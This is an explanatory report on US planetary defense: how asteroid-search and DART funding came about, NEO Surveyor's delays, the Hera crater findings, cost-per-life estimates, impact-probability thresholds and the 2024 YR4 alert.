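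Congress followed up on the goal. In November 2007 a House subcommittee held a hearing on how NASA planned to comply with the Act, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2007). The appropriations law for 2008 then ordered the National Academies to review NASA's approach to finding and deflecting near-Earth objects, according to the text of a 2008 NASA bill copied in Billion Year Plan's *nasa authorization language* (2008). The National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, published the review in early 2010.

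### Astronauts needed somewhere to go

Dreier observes that the case for an asteroid search was the same in 2010 as in 2005. Everyone already agreed that a large impact would be terrible and that someone should look for the objects. He reasons that something else must have changed, and he looks for it in NASA's plans for human spaceflight.

In 2009 a review committee convened by the Obama administration called NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon "unsustainable". It suggested other destinations on the way to Mars, including a near-Earth asteroid. In 2010 the administration proposed a budget for 2011 that cancelled the Moon programme and included more than five times as much money for asteroid searches. One reason it gave was that the asteroids NASA found "may be destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". Later that year it directed NASA to send people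 to an asteroid by 2025.

The second increase followed the same pattern. In its budget request for 2014, NASA proposed the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid, and it used this need to justify doubling the search budget to about $40 million.

These statements are good evidence that NASA connected the two programmes, but weaker evidence that the connection led to the funding increases, since people writing a budget request include any argument they think will help. Two increases are also a small sample.

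Later budgets offer a partial test of whether the search depended on astronaut plans. The Trump administration dropped the Asteroid Redirect Mission in 2017. If astronaut plans had been the search's only support, its funding should have fallen back towards $4 million. It fell from $43.9 million in 2017 to $35 million in 2018, but rose to $59 million in 2019. The astronaut plans may have started the increase in funding, but by then the search had enough other support to keep its funding.

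### The 2010 report and Chelyabinsk

Dreier also credits the National Research Council with helping to lay the scientific and policy foundations for the increase. Its report gave examples of what NASA could achieve with larger budgets, and the White House cited it in the budget request for 2011. The date of the first increase therefore fits the report and the new astronaut plans equally well.

The second increase came three years later and coincided with a new astronaut mission, so the report's influence on it is harder to see. NASA had also had a favourable cost-benefit study since 2003, but the budget had hardly moved. The 2010 report had the advantage of coming from outside NASA, at the request of appropriators. Perhaps it gave the White House a respectable plan, and the astronaut programme was a reason to fund it that year.

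Chelyabinsk came too late to influence the budget request for 2014, and the reaction in Congress suggests that it didn't make members eager to spend. At a House science committee hearing that spring, the chairman, Lamar Smith, held up a piece of the meteor in a plastic bag. Courthouse News reported that members still worried about the cost of finding asteroids, and Smith talked about "fiscally challenging times".

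One witness, Ed Lu, ran the B612 Foundation, a non-profit that was raising private money for an asteroid-hunting space telescope called Sentinel. Rohrabacher's own bill had directed NASA to hunt for asteroids, but he congratulated Lu "for not using taxpayer dollars". Lu said the telescope would cost less than a new museum wing and that B612 had raised a few million dollars the year before, but the foundation never built it.

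Dreier's employer campaigns for larger NASA budgets, so his account deserves some caution, though its figures come from public documents. He concludes that advocates will have to tie planetary defense to "more prosaic and immediate political needs", and finding such ties is a large part of a space lobbyist's job. But claiming that Congress had listened to the scientists would have been more flattering to his cause.

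### DART and a Maryland laboratory

According to Dreier, Congress began funding the DART concept in 2017, before NASA first proposed the mission in its budget request for 2019. Over 2017 and 2018, Congress gave planetary defense $36 million more than the White House had requested, and DART received $57 million. Some of DART's money came at the expense of asteroid searches and research, whose funding fell by $9 million in 2018 while DART's rose by $25 million.

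Dreier thinks Congress was probably interested in DART because it would keep engineers employed at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which would run the mission. The laboratory was finishing the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft built to study the Sun, and had no other planetary mission to manage.

The evidence for this is circumstantial, resting on the timing and on legislators' general habit of looking after employers at home. A deflection test was also a sensible next step after years of searching, and it may have appealed to members with no connection to Maryland. But the merits of the test alone do not explain why Congress moved ahead of NASA, and local interest would. A spacecraft also gave an established laboratory a reason to want planetary defense funded, which the search had not done.

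By the end of 2019, DART had received about $160 million, and NASA expected to spend about $150 million more. NASA intended DART to be the first in a series of planetary defense missions.

### NEO Surveyor

Funding for the telescope now called NEO Surveyor took much longer. Astronomers first proposed it in 2006 as NEOCam. It would detect the heat that asteroids give off, so it could find dark ones that reflect little visible light. From space, it could also look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can.

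For more than a decade, supporters of the NEOCam telescope entered it in NASA's competitions for planetary science missions, and NASA kept choosing others. The competitions were judged on science, and NEOCam was mainly meant to produce a list of dangerous asteroids, whereas a mission to an unexplored world could help answer questions about how planets formed. A group of scientists who advise NASA on asteroids and comets, cited by the NASA Office of Inspector General, linked the telescope's difficulties to a view among researchers that such applied work wasn't valuable. The scientific by-products that had helped build support in Congress for an asteroid search weren't enough to win.

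In September 2019 NASA stopped making the telescope compete for funding and moved it into the planetary defense budget. Two months earlier, astronomers had discovered an asteroid 60 to 130 m wide the same day it flew past Earth, well inside the Moon's orbit. The flyby may have helped bring about the change, although the telescope's supporters had been asking for it for some time.

The mission's funding remained unsteady after it was approved. In May 2021 NASA estimated that the mission would have a lifetime cost of $896 million to $991 million and launch in the first half of 2026. In November 2022 it committed to a cost of $1.6 billion and a launch no later than June 2028. The auditors attribute the higher cost and later launch to funding constraints. The project didn't receive all the money it requested for 2021, and in 2023 it received $90 million of the $174.2 million NASA had projected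 it would need.

Spending less in one year made the mission more expensive because the work took longer. Engineers concentrated on the telescope, the riskiest part, and postponed work on the spacecraft that would carry it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages the project, then had to renegotiate its contracts with the two main suppliers. The new terms added $136 million, and the launch slipped by a year and a half. The 2021 estimate came before engineers had finished the design, so part of the $600 million increase might have happened anyway.

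The 2023 shortfall also repeated what had happened after the Brown Act. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring NASA to prioritize NEO Surveyor and to report every year until it had found 90% of the objects over 140 m. The project then got about half the money it needed for the next fiscal year.

In early 2025 NASA was planning to launch in September 2027, with June 2028 still its formal deadline. The audit found the project within its cost and schedule limits but short of reserves. The known risks exceeded those reserves, leaving nothing for unexpected problems. In October 2026, NASA (2026) reported progress on the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component. The telescope should take 10 to 12 years to complete the survey, so even with a 2027 launch, NASA would reach the goal the Brown Act set for 2020 in 2037 at the earliest.

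### An office with one full-time employee

In September 2014 the Inspector General found that one NASA executive was managing a loose collection of asteroid research with few resources, and recommended a formal programme. NASA officials used that recommendation to justify opening the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. The recommendation explains the office more directly than the Chelyabinsk meteor does, which had struck three years earlier.

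By May 2025 the budget was many times larger, but the office still had only one full-time civil servant, with help from a contractor. Its part-time staff added up to about three full-time jobs. The office had to coordinate searches around the world and deal with other agencies and governments, and NASA's planetary defense strategy listed 42 tasks for the office and other parts of the agency. NASA had hired others to do most of the additional work but had added few people to plan it.

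NASA's managers had been told about this more than once. In July 2023 the agency's policy office drafted a review describing the shortage of staff and the competition for money with projects such as Mars Sample Return. The review was never released because officials expected NASA's leaders to object, and in March 2025 the agency announced that it was closing the policy office. In September 2023 the planetary defense office suggested new posts and a more senior rank for its head, but NASA hadn't acted on the suggestions by January 2025.

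The lack of staff made it harder to get money for later missions. Managers told the auditors that they couldn't promise future funding without a detailed long-term plan. The office found it hard to write one because it had too few people and didn't know how much money to expect.

Old equipment was another problem. The telescopes NASA uses for asteroid surveys were more than 21 years old on average, and one observatory had two cameras that needed replacing. The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, whose radar could measure asteroid orbits very precisely, collapsed in December 2020 after poor maintenance. The main radar left for tracking asteroids was an antenna at Goldstone, California, which NASA planned to take out of service for two years of repairs starting in 2026.

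The auditors' first recommendation was that NASA commit to stable funding for NEO Surveyor, or tell Congress promptly if it had to put other missions first. NASA agreed fully or partly with all six recommendations.

### The proposed cuts for 2026 and 2027

In May 2025, a month before the audit came out, the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24% and its science budget by 47%. Congress rejected nearly all of the cuts in January 2026, passing a final bill that reduced science funding by about 1%. The House passed it 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15.

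The White House spared the NEO Surveyor telescope when it proposed cutting NASA's science budget almost in half. It requested $266.3 million for the telescope, and Congress raised this to $300 million, nearly twice what all of planetary defense received in 2019.

The White House tried again in April 2026 with a 2027 request that would cut NASA's science budget by 46%. The Planetary Society counted 53 missions that would probably end, but NEO Surveyor again kept its funding. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, groups it with two other expensive missions that were close to launch, the Dragonfly probe to Saturn's moon Titan and the Roman space telescope. This suggests that the White House spared NEO Surveyor because NASA had nearly finished building it, not necessarily because it protects people.

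The funding of OSIRIS-APEX supports that reading. NASA plans to send this existing spacecraft to Apophis, a 370 m asteroid that will pass closer to Earth than many satellites in April 2029. The mission is part of NASA's science programme, but it would also help researchers learn how a potentially dangerous asteroid is structured. The White House proposed cancelling it in its 2026 budget request, but Congress provided $20 million to continue it.

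In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill for fiscal 2027 by 32 votes to 28, according to the University of Washington's *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*. The bill would hold NASA's total at $24.4 billion and cut science by $1.3 billion, a much smaller cut than the White House wanted. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that the bill includes at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor and $20 million for OSIRIS-APEX. AGU (2026) describes the NEO Surveyor money as enough to keep the launch on schedule. The Senate had not yet acted on its version.

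Most of this money is for building one telescope, NEO Surveyor, so it will stop when the telescope is finished. Projections in the 2025 audit show planetary defense funding dropping sharply after fiscal year 2027 and then staying flat. That would be enough to operate NEO Surveyor and continue the searches from the ground, but would leave nothing for another mission.

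## What did the money buy, and was it much for the risk?

By the end of 2025, astronomers had found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids over 1 km wide and a little under half of those over 140 m. NASA had also moved one small asteroid. The United States spent less than $3 billion on this work. One economist estimated that this spending implied a value for an American life of about a tenth of the usual figure, but the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions.

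### How many asteroids astronomers have found

The shares come from NASA's count for December 2025, and they hardly changed in 2026. *Как да спасим Земята от астероиди и защо още сме в сляпата зона*, a Bulgarian news article from 2026, reports that more than 880 of about 934 objects over 1 km (94%) had been found, along with 45% to 47% of those over 140 m.

The counts can also go down. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 objects over 1 km and 11,373 over 140 m. That December, NASA listed 873 and 11,343, probably because astronomers had revised some of the brightness values.

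Progress on the 140 m goal has been steady but slow. The NASA Office of Inspector General put completeness at 24% in 2014, and NASA estimated it at about 45% for April 2025. At that rate, roughly two percentage points a year, the existing telescopes would not reach 90% until the late 2040s, even if the remaining objects were as easy to find as the earlier ones. Two surveys, Catalina in Arizona and Pan-STARRS in Hawaii, have made 80% to 92% of each year's discoveries for a decade, according to the House Subcommittee on Space & Aeronautics' *From Detection to Deflection* (2025).

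*Астрономы каталогизировали 40-тысячный околоземный астероид* (2026) reports a lower figure from the European Space Agency (ESA), about 30% for objects of 100 to 300 m. This doesn't contradict NASA's figure, because ESA's range includes smaller objects and leaves out the largest, which are the easiest to find.

Researchers estimate the total population by correcting a survey's discoveries for the objects it missed, and their models disagree. Nugent and colleagues compared three models against the 10,502 objects over 140 m that astronomers had found by mid-2023. That count was 38%, 47% or just over 55% of the total, depending on the model, which implies totals of about 27,600, 22,300 and 19,000. Astronomers still have to find about 13,500 objects to reach 90% of the highest total, but fewer than 6,000 to reach 90% of the lowest.

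### How DART moved an asteroid

DART's target, Dimorphos, is a 151 m asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. This made the result easy to measure, because telescopes on Earth could time the orbit before and after the collision.

A spacecraft that hits an asteroid and stays there passes on its momentum, which is its mass times its speed. According to TecnoAndroid's *Sonda Hera vola a rettangoli attorno agli asteroidi di DART*, DART had a mass of 580 kg and hit at about 6.1 km per second:

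$$580 \text{ kg} \times 6{,}100 \text{ m/s} \approx 3.5 \text{ million kg m/s}$$

Dividing this by the asteroid's mass gives its change in speed. Nobody has yet measured that mass. The Bulgarian article gives a rough figure of 5.5 million tonnes, or 5.5 billion kg:

$$\frac{3.5 \text{ million kg m/s}}{5.5 \text{ billion kg}} \approx 0.0006 \text{ m/s} = 0.6 \text{ mm/s}$$

The measured change was 2.6 mm per second, about four times as much. The collision threw rock and dust backwards off the surface, which pushed the asteroid the other way, as exhaust pushes a rocket. UA.News' *Hera begins studying asteroid system after NASA DART test* also attributes part of the push to the debris.

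The factor of four depends on the assumed mass of 5.5 million tonnes, which may be too high. A sphere 151 m wide with that mass would be about three times as dense as water, which is a lot for a body covered in loose boulders. At 2.4 times the density of water, Dimorphos would weigh 4.3 million tonnes, and the total push would be about three times what the spacecraft alone could provide, so most of it would still have come from the debris.

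DART slowed Dimorphos down, so it dropped into a smaller orbit that takes less time to complete. For a small change of speed along a nearly circular orbit, the period changes by three times the percentage that the speed does:

$$\frac{\Delta T}{T} \approx 3 \times \frac{\Delta v}{v}$$

Dimorphos was orbiting Didymos at only about 17 cm per second, so a change of 2.6 mm per second altered its speed by 1.5% and shortened its orbital period by about 4.6%. The original orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes (*ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026), and 4.6% of that is 33 minutes, which matches the measured change.

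The same push would do less against an asteroid heading for Earth. By the same rule of three, if an asteroid orbiting the Sun changed speed by 2.6 mm per second, after ten years it would be about 2,500 km ahead of or behind where it would otherwise have been. Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, so one DART would have to hit an asteroid the size of Dimorphos roughly 26 years ahead to turn a direct hit into a miss. A later attempt would need a heavier spacecraft or several, so finding asteroids early makes deflecting them much cheaper.

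### What Hera found

ESA's Hera spacecraft, launched in October 2024 to inspect the damage, reached the two asteroids in November 2026. On 25 November the agency released the first close-up images, which show a crater the size of a stadium (ESA, *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact*, 2026).

Before Hera arrived, scientists disagreed about whether DART had left a crater, reshaped the asteroid or barely changed it. Patrick Michel, who leads the mission's science, said the answer was "all three at once". The crater spans the whole width of Dimorphos and the impact flattened the side DART hit, while the boulder fields elsewhere look as they did in 2022, according to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026). Dimorphos is also tumbling chaotically as it orbits.

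Hera also found hundreds of boulders, each a few metres across, circling the pair. DART may have knocked them loose, or they may be left over from the formation of Dimorphos, according to РБК-Україна's *Удар NASA залишив гігантський кратер на астероїді*. Hera's controllers have to allow for them as the spacecraft moves closer.

The most important measurement for planetary defense is still to come. In January 2027, Hera is due to release two small satellites, one carrying a radar to look inside an asteroid. The mission should also measure the mass of Dimorphos, which would let researchers replace the guess in the calculation above and work out how much of the push came from debris.

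### What one test leaves open

DART showed that a spacecraft can measurably change a small asteroid's orbit by hitting it, but not how another asteroid would respond. A solid rock might throw out much less debris than Dimorphos did, and so move less. Michael Kueppers, Hera's mission scientist, told Reuters that researchers need to understand the effects on Dimorphos before they can use the method on another asteroid (The Straits Times, *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft*).

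Size is a harder limit. The astronomer David Jewitt pointed out that an asteroid ten times as wide as Dimorphos would need 1,000 DARTs for the same small shift, because it would have about 1,000 times the mass. A 1 km asteroid would need about 290. Jewitt's team also used the Hubble telescope to photograph dozens of boulders, the largest about 7 m wide, drifting away from Dimorphos. Pieces that small would mostly break up in the atmosphere, but if a deflection mission shattered a larger asteroid close to Earth, bigger fragments could still hit.

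There is also no spacecraft comparable to DART ready to launch, according to Nancy Chabot, who led the mission (cited in Particle.news' *NASA Warns Thousands of Mid‑Sized Asteroids Remain Undetected as Deflection Capability Lags*). NASA chose DART's target and launch date years ahead, which might not be possible with an asteroid headed for Earth.

Exercises with imaginary asteroids have gone less well than DART did. In *The Worst Case*, the philosopher Marks (2022) notes that specialists rehearse a response at the Planetary Defense Conferences, and that only one of their attempts to stop an asteroid had succeeded by 2022. That attempt used nuclear explosives. The organizers presumably make these exercises difficult on purpose, so the results are weak evidence about how a real attempt would go.

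### What the spending implies about the value of a life

Judith Chevalier, an economist, wanted to know what the US government has actually paid to reduce a risk of extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, was responding to a paper by Charles Jones on how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, and she used asteroids as a test case. Her calculation has four steps:

1. An impact that could end civilization has a yearly chance of 1 in 700,000. A "city-killer", an asteroid able to destroy a city, has a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000, and a 2% chance of landing in the United States, which covers about 2% of Earth's surface. Together these come to about 2.4 in a million.
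2. NASA's work since 2015 has halved that risk. Over ten years, the reduction adds up to 12 in a million.
3. Multiplied by 340 million Americans, that is about 4,100 expected lives saved.
4. The work cost $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per life.

Jones's benchmark for the value of a statistical life is $7.5 million, ten times as much. Chevalier concludes that spending is probably low by the government's own standards. Her cost figure is deliberately generous, since she puts spending at under $2 billion from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025.

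The first step adds the two probabilities and multiplies by the whole population, which wrongly treats a city-killer as if it killed every American. One million deaths would be a more sensible figure, and even that is high for an average impact. In NASA-led simulations of an asteroid about 150 m wide, the blast destroyed everything within 9 miles, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *25 bin katil asteroitten sadece yüzde 45'i biliniyor! Yetkililer açıkladı*. At the average US population density, only about 20,000 people live in an area that size.

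If we assume one million deaths, the spending comes to about $1.2 million per life. Lowering the assumed toll further makes almost no difference, because nearly all the expected deaths now come from the 1 in 700,000 event. Each of the other rows in this table keeps the one-million figure and changes one more assumption.

| Assumption | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Chevalier's original | $0.75 million |
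| A city-killer kills one million Americans | $1.2 million |
| The larger impact kills a quarter of Americans, not all | $4.9 million |
| Work since 2015 removed 5% of the risk from large objects, not half | $12 million |
| The benefits last 50 years, not ten | $0.25 million |
| Lives in every country count equally | $0.05 million |

In 1993, Morrison, Chapman and Slovic defined a global catastrophe as one that kills at least a quarter of the world's population. An impact that ends civilization could kill far more, so the true figure may be anywhere between the second and third rows.

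The halving is the weakest input, and Chevalier calls it a "guess". Astronomers had found 90% of objects over 1 km by the end of 2010 and about 95% by 2025. Discoveries since 2015 therefore removed at most about a twentieth of the original risk from large objects, and DART's method does little against an asteroid that size. On this assumption, the government paid more than the benchmark for each American life.

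That row is unfair to the later spending because much of the money went to NEO Surveyor, which NASA hasn't launched and which has therefore produced no benefits yet. The row also leaves out the cheap survey that achieved most of the risk reduction. Chevalier's $3 billion is large enough to cover the whole search since 1998 as well. Crediting that money with removing 95% of the risk from large objects lowers the cost to about $0.65 million per life, close to her original figure.

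The last two rows matter because a catalogue of orbits stays useful for decades if someone keeps it up to date, and it helps protect every country. Chevalier left foreign lives out because she was asking what Americans would pay to protect themselves.

A low cost per life doesn't by itself show that the government spent too little. Someone who buys a smoke alarm for $10 might have been willing to pay $1,000. Chevalier deals with this by assuming constant returns, meaning each further dollar would buy as much safety as the last. The asteroid search hasn't worked that way, because the largest objects were both the deadliest and the easiest to find.

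Additional money would be better spent on telescopes than on spacecraft until astronomers have found most of the dangerous asteroids. Ten DART-like spacecraft kept ready for launch would cost about $3.25 billion, according to a Washington Post estimate cited by Türkiye Gazetesi. In the rough update of NASA's 2003 cost-benefit study, the remaining risk is about 55 expected deaths a year worldwide from blast and tsunamis. If the spacecraft prevented all of these deaths for ten years, each life saved would cost $5.9 million, a little less than the benchmark. In practice they would prevent far fewer, because most of the deaths would come from asteroids that nobody has found yet.

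### The largest impactors

Joel Marks objects that planetary defense neglects the worst case. Since no known large asteroid will hit Earth in the next century, governments have turned to smaller ones that could destroy a city. He thinks this leaves people exposed to an undiscovered object about 10 km wide, like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Such an object would most likely be a comet from the outer solar system. Telescopes might not detect it until it was about as close to the Sun as Jupiter is, and it could then reach Earth in less than a year. Building and testing a mission to intercept it would take far longer.

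According to Marks, nuclear explosives are the only mature technology that could stop such an object, so he wants governments to keep nuclear devices ready for launch or already in position. He sets the limit at 10 km because other researchers have calculated that existing technology could deal with an object that size at short notice if governments prepared in advance.

Marks's main complaint is about how experts use the word "risk". Risk combines the probability of an event with the harm it would do, and he thinks officials who dismiss the largest impacts consider only the probability. He found an example in a draft National Academies report, which said that the risk from long-period comets was much lower than the risk from near-Earth objects. Comets hit perhaps 100 times less often than asteroids, but a comet can carry more than 100 times the energy. After Marks complained, "risk" was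 changed to "probability" in the report.

The usual reply is that these impacts are too rare to be urgent, since objects about 10 km wide hit roughly once in 100 million years and people may have centuries to develop something safer than a nuclear device. Marks answers that the next one could still appear tomorrow, but that is true of every unlikely event, so it can't show how much to spend.

Marks is right that the harm has to count as well as the probability. An impact that killed all 8 billion people once in 100 million years would cause an average of 80 deaths a year. At $7.5 million per life, preventing them all would be worth about $600 million a year, twice what the United States spent on planetary defense in 2025. So the rarity of these impacts doesn't make them negligible. But $600 million is an upper limit for this method, because astronomers have already found most asteroids that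 large and ruled them out as threats. Counting only American lives reduces it to about $25 million a year. Also counting the future generations that extinction would prevent could justify far more.

The nuclear devices are a bigger problem than the money. Suppose that keeping them ready raised the yearly chance of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people. An increase of 1 in 1.25 million, which is too small for anyone to measure, would cause 80 expected deaths a year, as many as the devices could prevent. Marks replies that any technology powerful enough to stop a 10 km object could also be misused, so waiting for a better technology may gain nothing.

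## What do governments do when a small probability attaches to a real asteroid?

Governments watch the asteroid, warn one another, and usually learn within weeks that it will miss. Space agencies have agreed on action thresholds, the probabilities at which they begin a stated response. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached two of these thresholds in January 2025, when its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 passed 1%. The chance peaked at 3.1%, then fell to almost zero before anyone had to decide whether to pay for a mission.

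### Why the chance often rises before it falls

The background risk from undiscovered asteroids is an average, such as one impact by an object of 50 m or more every 3,000 to 5,000 years, with no specific date or place. For a known asteroid, astronomers calculate the probability that it will hit Earth on a particular date. The asteroid will either hit or miss, and the probability reflects how well they know its orbit.

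The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on a single day in 2032 peaked at about 100 times the background chance of an impact over a whole year. The asteroid had been part of that background risk all along, so finding it didn't make Earth any less safe.

After a few nights of observations, astronomers may know the day on which an asteroid will pass Earth years later, but not exactly where it will be. Its possible positions form a long, thin region. Suppose this region is a line 1.3 million km long, every point on it is equally likely, and Earth, which is about 13,000 km wide, lies somewhere on it. The chance of an impact is Earth's share of the line:

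$$\frac{13{,}000 \text{ km}}{1{,}300{,}000 \text{ km}} = 1\%$$

New observations shorten the line. If Earth is still on it, Earth takes up a larger share and the chance goes up. If Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. This is what would happen to 100 asteroids that all started at 1%:

| Length of the line | Asteroids that could still hit | Chance for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300,000 km | 100 | 1% |
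| 325,000 km | 25 | 4% |
| 130,000 km | 10 | 10% |
| 13,000 km | 1 | 100% |

The chance of impact rises for every asteroid that astronomers haven't yet ruled out, and nearly all of those asteroids still miss. A rise from 1% to 4% is therefore no reason to expect another rise. In practice, the asteroid is more likely to be near the middle of the line than near the ends, so the chance often falls over several days instead of dropping to zero at once.

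### The false alarm of 1998

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the world's clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that an asteroid called 1997 XF11 would pass about 46,000 km from Earth in October 2028. Astronomers thought it was about a mile wide, and Marsden said he couldn't entirely rule out a collision. The next day, astronomers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found the asteroid in photographs from 1990. They now had eight years of data instead of three months, and the predicted distance grew to about 960,000 km, more than twice the distance to the Moon.

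Paul Chodas and Donald Yeomans, also at the laboratory, calculated that the original observations already ruled out an impact in 2028. The line of possible positions passed close to Earth but did not cross it. Marsden had published the most likely distance rather than a probability of impact. A second group could have caught the problem before the announcement.

NASA responded by asking the astronomers it funded to check such predictions with one another before publicizing them. In 1999 the International Astronomical Union endorsed the Torino scale, which Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had created to rate impact threats for the public. Binzel had presented an early version in 1995, so the false alarm helped get the scale adopted but did not inspire it.

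The scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. Level 0 means no meaningful hazard, and levels 8 to 10 mean a collision is certain. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. A level 3 encounter merits attention from the public and officials if it is less than ten years away, but the scale doesn't require anyone to act.

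### The thresholds

Two UN-endorsed groups handle the international response. NASA coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and astronomers that warns governments. The European Space Agency (ESA) chairs the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which space agencies work out possible missions.

SMPAG adopted the first three thresholds below in 2017. The last two are US benchmarks from the National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021).

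| Response | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 m | No limit |
| Governments start planning preparations on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning possible missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |
| United States considers a reconnaissance mission | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years, with enough time to fly the mission (probably over 3 years) |
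| United States considers deflecting or breaking up the asteroid | Over 10% | Depends on the damage | Within 50 years |

The final benchmark also requires that the mission be feasible and much more likely to reduce the chance of an impact than to increase it, and that waiting for better data would make success much less likely. The impact must be likely either to kill roughly 100 or more people in the United States despite evacuation, or to cost the country more than the mission would.

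The National Science and Technology Council estimated that a mission would cost $400 million to $800 million. An impact like Chelyabinsk, which did about $33 million in damage, wouldn't qualify for one. An object of at least 50 m over a populated part of the United States probably would, as would one of 140 m over North America or 300 m anywhere. If damage on that scale would occur only in other countries, the protocols call for the United States to consult its partners but set no benchmark.

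These conditions are based on the damage if the asteroid hits, without multiplying it by the chance that it will. Under the protocols, a 10% chance of $1 billion in damage could justify a $400 million mission, even though the expected loss is only $100 million. A 5% chance of killing a million people falls below the 10% threshold, despite an expected loss of 50,000 lives. Fixed percentages are easier to agree on in advance than a full calculation, but they work badly when the possible damage varies this much. Officials could still act below the threshold, since it only determines when the country should "consider" a mission.

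The lower threshold for reconnaissance makes more sense because a small spacecraft is much cheaper than a deflection mission, and its data could show that deflection is unnecessary. A 2019 NASA study estimated that a small mission to Apophis would cost about $69 million.

### 2024 YR4

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth at about twice the Moon's distance. Three groups, at NASA, ESA and an Italian service called NEODyS, independently calculated about a 0.05% chance of an impact on 22 December 2032. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*, NASA's review of the response, describes what followed:

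- **27 January 2025:** All three groups agree that the chance has passed 1%, which puts the asteroid at level 3 on the Torino scale.
- **28 January:** NASA notifies its own leaders, the White House science office, the State Department, the Space Force and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).
- **29 January:** IAWN notifies SMPAG and the UN's space office, giving a chance of 1.3%.
- **30 January:** The UN office notifies member states.
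- **5 February:** SMPAG decides that it is too early to recommend any missions.
- **18 February:** NASA's estimate peaks at 3.1%, while ESA has 2.8% and NEODyS 2.3%.
- **20 February:** The chance falls below 1%.
- **24 February:** IAWN closes the case.

The UN had never before sent its members a formal notice of this kind, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) later put the chance of impact at 0.004%.

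The asteroid was an estimated 40 to 90 m wide and probably met SMPAG's threshold for planning missions, but the group treated the threshold as guidance. Telescopes could follow the asteroid until April or May, so SMPAG expected to lose little by waiting. NASA declined to publish a map of places the asteroid might hit, because the map would leave out the much larger region of space where the asteroid would miss Earth. An amateur published one anyway, and a newspaper redrew it to include several countries that weren't on the original.

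Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a placement at NASA's planetary defense office, interviewed 36 specialists and concluded that the response had worked. NASA and IAWN had notified everyone the rules required, and at least 63 telescopes and other instruments had supplied more than 500 observations. He was reviewing the office where he worked, so his conclusion warrants some caution, but he also found several weaknesses.

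The most serious problem was the loss of radar. If the Arecibo telescope had still been standing, it could have measured the asteroid's orbit within a week of discovery as precisely as other telescopes did by the following June. Those measurements would have had a reasonable chance of keeping the asteroid's rating from reaching level 3. The Goldstone radar in California could have tried to observe the asteroid only until about 29 December. Nobody yet knew the asteroid mattered, and the radar's three operators were away for the holidays.

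NASA also relied on very few people. In January, wildfires forced the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to close and shut down its servers, and one analyst, Davide Farnocchia, kept calculating the orbit from his home in Idaho. Borzych recommended more staff for NASA's office, automatic alerts as soon as an asteroid reaches level 1, and time on the James Webb Space Telescope reserved for planetary defense. NASA also lists a January 2026 study, *The Impact Hazard Assessment for Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*.

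### If the chance had stayed at 3%

The decision would have been much harder if the asteroid had faded from view before astronomers could rule out an impact. Early in February 2025, astronomers at IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* expected the chance of impact to fall below 0.1%, but saw a real possibility that it would still be significant when observations ended. Astronomers would then have had to wait until the asteroid returned in 2028, leaving four years to prepare, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*.

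A rough calculation from the DART test shows how much a delay might have reduced the deflection of 2024 YR4. The asteroid is about 60 m wide, so it has about a sixteenth of the mass of Dimorphos, the asteroid DART hit. If it responded as Dimorphos did, a similar spacecraft would shift its position by about 4,000 km for each year between the collision and the predicted impact. A spacecraft that hit at the end of 2028 could have moved it 16,000 km by December 2032, which is more than Earth's radius of 6,400 km. If planning had started only in 2028, the spacecraft might not have arrived until the end of 2031, and the shift would have been about 4,000 km. The collision might also have broken up such a small asteroid.

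At a 3% chance of impact, the US benchmarks would have supported reconnaissance but not deflection. Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* (2025) reports that Patrick Michel of the Hera mission thought deflecting or destroying 2024 YR4 was "not infeasible" but would have left no room for error.

### The Moon

As the risk to Earth disappeared, the chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon on the same day in 2032 rose. It was 1.7% in February 2025, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), and later reached 3.8%. In June, after one more observation by the Webb telescope, NASA (2025) raised it to 4.3%.

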